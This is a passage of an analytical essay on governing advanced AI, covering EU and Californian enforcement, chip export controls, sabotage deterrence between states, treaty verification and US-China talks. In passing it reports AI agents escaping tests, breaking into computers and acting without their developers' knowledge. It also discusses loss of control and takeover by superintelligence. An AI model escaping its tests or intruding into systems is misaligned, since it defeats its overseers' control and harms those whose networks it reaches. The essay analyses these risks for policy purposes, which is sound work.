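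Evaluators who work inside a company could see more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to allowing such evaluators in September, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to match him. These evaluators would verify rather than enforce, so their effect depends on what they may publish and whether anyone acts on it. Anthropic's February policy is a partial model. It lets outside reviewers of the company's risk reports publish their disagreements, except for confidential details, but requires a review only in narrow circumstances.

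California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. This makes the promises in the framework enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so missing a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not violate the law. Illinois also has an audit law, and a company that skips a required audit breaks the law.

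European penalties are much larger. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

| Instrument | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | Reputation, and perhaps the government's goodwill |
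| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working in the company | Reputation, if they can publish |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of turnover, or loss of access to the market |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A fine of $1 million might work more like the late fines at the Haifa day-care centres.

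By early December, Europe had moved slowly towards using these powers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said investigations could still follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), though some newspapers already call this an investigation.

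A fine might also lead to a court case, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these agents were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the law applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Commission also has trouble finding out what happened. Developers must report serious incidents to it, and Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

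## Can a leading state make AI safe by coercion, without agreement?

The European Commission can demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies want to sell in Europe. Neither the United States nor China has similar leverage over the other. A government that distrusts its rival's promises might still try to make AI safe on its own terms. It could stay so far ahead that the rival has to accept its conditions, block the rival's access to the chips it needs, or threaten to wreck any project that nears a decisive advantage.

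### Bargaining from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted the American government to protect the laboratories from spies and keep a lead large enough that it could give up some of it to work on safety. A six-month pause to fix a dangerous system would use up a two-month lead but not a two-year one. He thought that once America was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal in which China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and America would share its peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone.

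Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar a few months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become more isolated, until they preferred joining it to competing with it.

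Both plans end in an agreement, but only after one side has won. This creates what Fearon calls a commitment problem, because the larger America's lead, the less credible its promise not to interfere. China might therefore prefer to gamble on catching up or on sabotage while it still could. America could make its promise more credible by giving China something early that it could not take back, such as computing power, but that would shrink its lead.

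Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund named after his essay. In January 2026 Amodei still wanted to keep chips from China, saying that selling them was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". By September he was also calling for global cooperation and for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, according to the news agency ANI. The two positions are compatible, since a country that is further ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But a rival might reasonably suspect that cooperation is meant to preserve the lead.

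### The security dilemma

When one state takes steps to protect itself, it can make another state less safe, and the second state's response can leave the first less safe than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when both states want only safety. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

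AI does badly on the second count, because the data centre that trains a model to repair software can also train one to break into it. To Beijing, an American lead meant to buy time for safety tests would look much like one meant for domination. Beijing would be partly right to worry, because the entente was supposed to produce military superiority.

This problem is the basis of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of racing see the payoffs, and then revise the payoffs twice.

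| One side | The other side | As supporters of racing see it | Counting the dangers of a joint race | Doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects the dangers of moving quickly. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list five ways that AI could lead to catastrophe, including a preventive war and a gradual handover of power to machines. Making AI systems do what their users intend would by itself remove only one of the five. The second revision reflects doubts about whether winning the race would let a country dominate the others. That might take a lead of many steps rather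 than one, and rivals could stay close by stealing the leader's models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, racing earns the same as holding back if the rival holds back and more if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. They say that readers should attend to the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, but that order still favours racing. The payoffs would have to change again to favour restraint. They think cooperation has benefits of its own, and if these raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, a state that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back would do better to hold back too.

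Their stronger point is that a state's own conduct affects those odds. They cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed it racing towards AGI. If so, an American race could prompt China to start one. Supporters of racing can answer that China might start later, or in secret, whatever America does. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as the wider rivalry between the two countries does.

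### Keeping chips out of reach

A country can also stay ahead by slowing its rival down. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold, because very few companies can make them and those companies depend on American technology. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by November 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, along with companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country.

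American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that exempted certain allies. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called the system "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration never enforced it. A year later it moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, which provoked Amodei's comparison with North Korea.

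The older controls also let a Chinese company that could not import chips rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

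That allows ordinary business but not the training of a leading model. At a realistic 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than two years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

Suppliers cannot avoid asking who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though American companies that report monthly are exempt. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the owner must get permission if it starts using them to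 serve restricted customers above the limit.

The rule adds up computing power only across linked data centres, so a Chinese company might rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. It could not easily train one huge model that way, but it could run separate experiments or serve its users. The rule also dropped a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the policy now depends even more on controlling chips.

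Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the evidence of their effect is indirect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money, which suggests the controls hurt. But later that year DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models, trained on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits of the time. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

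Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 have stayed only months behind the leaders. The controls may have kept China from catching up or made little difference, but they haven't produced the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

NIPP, an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over its inputs. On that view, denying chips matters more than negotiating limits. But coercing one country this way requires many others to remain willing to help. American officials depend on Malaysian data centres to check their customers, and on Dutch and Taiwanese companies to withhold machines and chips.

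### What denial could mean for Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and could attack. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that China has a powerful reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips, and that cutting China off removes that reason. If AI turns out to be as important as nuclear weapons and China cannot have it, China gains by making sure that nobody else can, and Thompson thinks it could destroy TSMC relatively easily.

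Suppose China values its own access to these chips at 30, values depriving America of them at 40, and expects to lose 100 from the resulting war. Destroying TSMC would leave China 90 worse off if it had access and 60 worse off if it didn't. The controls make an attack less damaging to China, as Thompson says, but still not worthwhile unless depriving America is worth more than 100. That could happen if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was about to gain a decisive advantage. The figures are invented, but they show that Thompson's argument depends on both the controls and a very high estimate of what AI is worth.

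People who favour controls can make three replies. China still buys less advanced chips from TSMC, so it would lose something by destroying the factories. It is trying to build its own chip industry anyway, so its dependence on Taiwan may not last even if America sells freely. And chips sold to China could strengthen the forces that would attack Taiwan. That last reply is close to Amodei's view, since nobody would arm North Korea to make it more dependent. Thompson, who prefers selling chips, acknowledges that doing so would probably give China autonomous weapons much sooner.

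### Threatening to wreck the project

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more direct form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state in sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons good enough to disarm its nuclear rivals, who could not rely on its promise to leave them alone. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and would rather sabotage it than wait for the outcome.

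Rival states also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war.

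The saboteur would first interfere covertly with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The rival could back down at each step. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is not encouraging, because inspectors could not account for Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. They want the threat to hold for some years, until states can check that nobody is building superintelligence.

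Coercion can work only if a state can recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a war as bad as the outcome it feared.

### Would a state know when to strike?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because everyone agrees on what counts as a launch. Wildeford and Delaney say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no such trigger, so a state could move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help.

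*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium on advanced AI, objects that this line is drawn as late as it could be. AI systems already do part of AI research, and their share may rise gradually, with no obvious moment when human help ends. Systems that get better at programming tend to get better at AI research too, and developers can improve a model a good deal after training it. If developers have trouble predicting what their own systems will do, foreign spies will find it even harder.

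Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival seems to want to test the threshold. This is a fair point about deterring the rival, but the state that has to decide whether to attack still needs to know what is happening.

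Suppose that 1,000 foreign AI projects look alarming but only 5 per cent are near a decisive advantage, and that intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the projects that are near one and mistakenly flag 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Near a decisive advantage | Not near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30 per cent, are correct. A government that struck every flagged project would hit 95 that were not near the threshold and still miss ten dangerous ones. As with mass surveillance, most flags are wrong because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones.

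Such a threat could still deter, because a state that stays away from the threshold cuts its chance of being flagged from 80 per cent to 10. But if the attacker is 30 per cent confident that a flagged project is dangerous, and a strike has an even chance of stopping it, the strike would have a 15 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. If it also had a 20 per cent chance of starting an equally bad war, the attacker would do better to hold off. A flag with that level of confidence could justify a demand for an explanation or a small act of covert interference, which is the best argument for Hendrycks's gradual steps.

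Better information would make the flags much more reliable. If the agencies wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects, about 80 per cent of flags would be right. Inspectors are more likely than spies to achieve that error rate. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't believable until the state can see what it is threatening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

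Another difficulty is that a recursion might leave no time to notice it, let alone respond. Some people think it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, the two would fall back on an earlier line, and states would need inspections to enforce it.

### Could sabotage stop it?

Stuxnet, the most famous act of sabotage by software, damaged Iran's enrichment plant, but MIRI notes that the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy, so a cyberattack might set them back only weeks. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments and often sabotage each other's projects. In those the essay's author had seen, even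 missile strikes slowed AI development without stopping it. A small number of games is limited evidence, but nobody has better. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from trying. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and a sabotaged attempt loses it 10. Trying is then the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of working. If the saboteur also did enough other damage to bring the loss to 100, a 50 per cent chance would be enough to deter the attempt. So the saboteur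 has to be almost certain of stopping the project or be willing to attack other targets as well. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on those wider attacks, which are far more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose slower methods that alarm people less. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think sabotage could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres.

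### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target of sabotage could in turn deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, and if Washington expected that, it would ignore their threats of sabotage.

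They also list the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a state will hesitate to build something that is likely to be wrecked, whoever wrecks it. They are right that the expected loss is a deterrent, but they also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault will miss the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

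Mazarr and his colleagues think the worst outcome is "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates this danger and that MAIM is only meant to manage it, through agreed steps, regular talks and inspections. They argue that states that feared for their survival would consider sabotage anyway. They are right that an unmanaged race could be worse, but most of the features that make their version safer require considerable agreement between the rivals. Their minimal version needs no treaty, but their critics' objections apply most strongly to it.

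The two camps disagree about how well countries should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, because each side's vulnerability reassures the other. Mazarr wants the United States to promise formally not to attack China's AI infrastructure, and to disperse, hide and defend its own so that nobody is tempted to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, also recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

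The security dilemma arises here too, because a rival cannot tell whether a government with a hidden, well-defended data centre fears attack or is preparing to dominate. Mazarr is relaxed about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that gives anyone control over everyone else. In that case, a rival can tolerate a data centre it cannot see into. If Hendrycks is right that a small lead could suddenly become an enormous one, hiding a project would be very dangerous, but rivals would also have the least time to check whether an alarm was false.

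## Could an agreement on AI be checked and enforced?

Governments that fear each other's hidden AI projects could agree to limit such projects and allow inspections. But inspections alone don't deter cheating, because a government that wants to cheat will weigh what it could gain against the chance of getting caught and the penalty it would then face.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. A cheat that keeps its gain expects to pay *pF*, so cheating doesn't pay if *pF* ≥ *G*, which means

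*F* ≥ *G* / *p*.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side that rushed while its rival held back got 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the penalty must be at least 4 points to cancel that gain on average. If rushing earns 50 points instead of 5, the gain is 47 and the penalty must be at least 94. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, but never below 47, because with a smaller penalty even a side that was certain to be caught would gain by rushing.

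Perhaps no group of countries could impose a penalty that large. If cheating brings a decisive advantage, the country that cheated can refuse to accept the penalty, so writing a larger one into the treaty would not deter cheating.

A member that is caught cheating early loses the gain, *G*, and also suffers the penalty, *F*. It gets *G* only if nobody notices, so cheating brings no expected net gain if *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, where *p* is the chance of being caught early. Suppose the largest penalty the other members could impose is 20.

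| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Detection needed if the others stop the project first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 47 | No chance is high enough | 70% |
| 200 | No chance is high enough | 91% |

When the temptation to break an agreement is large, the agreement can work only if its members find a prohibited project before it succeeds and can physically stop it. The timing of detection hardly matters when the temptation is small.

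### What inspectors could look for

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors have something physical to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, describes six fairly independent ways to check a country's declarations. Verifiers have to confirm that what the country declared is true, including which models it trained and how they scored on tests, and that it left nothing out, whether at known or secret data centres.

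| Method | How ready it is | What a rival would learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Basic versions are common, but versions that could withstand a hostile state need more research | Ideally only whether the chips' logs match the declaration | Each side must trust the other's chip suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design or identify suitable ones | Ideally only whether the traffic matches the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
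| Sensors that measure things like power use | The sensors may exist, but the analysis is unfinished | Rough activity levels, and more if verifiers re-run some of the work | Both sides need a computing cluster they trust for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Whatever staff report | Nobody knows how many would come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Whatever staff say | Nobody knows how often interviews would expose a lie |
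| National intelligence | In use already | Whatever spies and satellites find | Other countries have trouble checking the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one of these methods could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose each method has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation in time, and that the methods fail independently. The three that rely on people would together catch 66 per cent of violations, just short of the 70 per cent needed in the table above, while all six would catch 88 per cent. But in a country where staff are afraid to talk, whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably fail together.

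Governments can make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. But more access also makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security worse.

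A limit on the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve users but would be little use in a large training run, and inspectors could confirm this without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. However, the limit could become less effective because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

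Verifying that a model is safe is much harder than verifying how much computing went into it. Two governments might both trust a model's reported score on a test of dangerous abilities and still not know whether the test measures the danger. Scher and Thiergart considered the science of such tests immature and judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

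If AI chips could block forbidden work, punishment would be less important. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could record the traffic and sign statements about it. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

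The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train. A rival would learn that the statement was true, but not the exact amount or how the model worked. This would work somewhat like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant.

The same device could block training runs above a limit or require several governments to approve them. It could also need an update from its owner every few months to keep working, so that members could revise the rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would help when deterrence fails, as with terrorists who don't care about punishment or states powerful enough to resist it. In the formula, the device would reduce the gain from cheating rather than increase the penalty.

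Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say early versions may have to compromise on security. Chips without the device would need to be monitored another way. Establishing trust may be as hard as the engineering, because China would have to believe that devices on American-designed chips contained no hidden controls, and the United States would have to believe the same of Chinese ones. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be public and the supply chain open to monitoring by all sides.

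Whoever sets the rules on these devices could also shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the devices. That protects against one government acting alone, but not against a few powerful governments joining against a weaker one.

### A worked design

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The table compares the limits with what 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025,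 could do.

| Operations in a training run | Time on 16 H100 chips | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Up to a week | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | A week to two years | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Over two years | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is strict, at about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used to train its V3 model. The draft treaty also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train models that exist when it takes effect.

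Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor it continuously. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards and ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

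Continuous monitoring is essential because a large data centre could break the limit before inspectors arrive. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit on computation in under three hours. The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but it gives the host country 24 hours to admit inspectors. In that time, such a data centre could do more than eight times the permitted computation. A much larger run of 10²⁷ operations would take it nearly four months, so inspectors might still arrive in time to prevent the most dangerous violations.

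An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch tried to abolish vetoes over punishment in 1946 and got no treaty. Scher and colleagues accept vetoes in order to have both powers in the treaty. To compensate, they would give both governments all the information the treaty's technical body collects and leave their intelligence agencies free to look for more. If the United States blocked an inspection, China could treat that as a warning and prepare to leave the treaty.

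Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, much as American export controls already restrict sales to China. Scher and colleagues hope access to chips would encourage countries to join. If a member or an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Gathering chips in known places would make disruption easier, because other members could find and disable them.

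These measures could overwhelm a small country. But for the United States or China, the penalty might be little more than the end of the agreement, which would not deter a government that thought it could win before the other country responded.

### Could the limits last?

Inspectors may not find every chip. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to locate, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. At the efficiency they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in about 12 days.

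Such a breach would be serious but probably not decisive, because the limit is far below what leading models use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation as the limit allows. The treaty could therefore still work despite a few missed clusters, provided training methods didn't improve much.

Algorithms have improved quickly so far. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run just under the lower limit, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

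This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. It also lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

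I think the research ban is the weakest part of the design. Inspectors can't detect an idea by its electricity use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI. When they wrote, it wasn't obvious that existing AI did enough research to matter, but Rendall and colleagues now describe coding agents as crucial to building AI. If AI systems can do much of the forbidden research, inspectors will have to monitor how people use existing models as well as whether anyone trains new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more intrusive, and perhaps impossible if governments wait too long.

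The treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments great power over everyone else. Other countries would have to accept limits they couldn't change, and scientists everywhere might have to answer questions from American and Chinese officials about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is more dangerous to liberty, because control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. They suggest narrow powers and shared control as safeguards, and the council could admit more members.

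Their reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. A government that doesn't may see the treaty as a way for two leading countries to keep everyone else behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal too, and nearly every country joined it, but it let members develop civilian nuclear power. The AI treaty would let members use existing models but stop them from building better general-purpose ones, which is a greater sacrifice for a country that hopes to catch up. The treaty would also depend on Taiwan's chip factories, though Taiwan might not be able to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

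They don't claim governments are ready for any of this. They propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adding limits as political support grows.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether anything would come of it. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

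In late September the United States and China agreed to continue their talks and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

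On 19 November, Trump told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He met Xi later that day. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, reporting that he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

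Trump sounded more open to rules after the meeting. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". This is compatible with his speech if he objects to a global regulator but not to a bargain with China. What Trump described is still far from MIRI's draft, under which Chinese inspectors could stop an American company from training a model. Bessent said the same week that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead.

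| Commitment | Status by late November 2026 | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments declared it in 2024 | Almost nothing |
| Humans take part in decisions on major military action | Bessent announced it, and China's wording is broader | Almost nothing |
| Each side warns the other about serious AI incidents | The two sides are setting up a channel | Whether it received a warning about an incident that reached its own networks |
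| The two sides share testing practices | Bessent expects it | The documents, but not whether laboratories follow them |
| Limits on large training runs | No agreement | Chips and large data centres, if it had access, and computation once better tools exist |

Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the promise about military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also had to decide what counts as a major action and how much a human must do. If an officer approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds, that may not be the kind of involvement Xi or Trump intended. Hardware may not help much. Petrie and colleagues call checks on military systems speculative, partly because it would be very hard to guarantee that the monitored chip stayed in a weapon once a war began.

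The promise may still hold in peacetime, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. A crisis could quickly make it harder to keep, because a commander might think that waiting for human approval would mean losing.

The incident channel is more practical, but it depends on what each government knows about its own companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. He thinks a likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

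Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives it a reason to refuse a freeze, though not to refuse a warning about an agent loose in its hospitals. If both governments set up reporting systems, they will learn more about accidents in their own laboratories. They would need that information before they could promise a rival anything about such accidents.

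## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about power and law?

A government can make promises to a rival about its own AI companies only if it can make those companies comply. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude, its AI model, and declared the company a security risk when it refused. By the end of September one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the government.

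### From a contract to a blacklist

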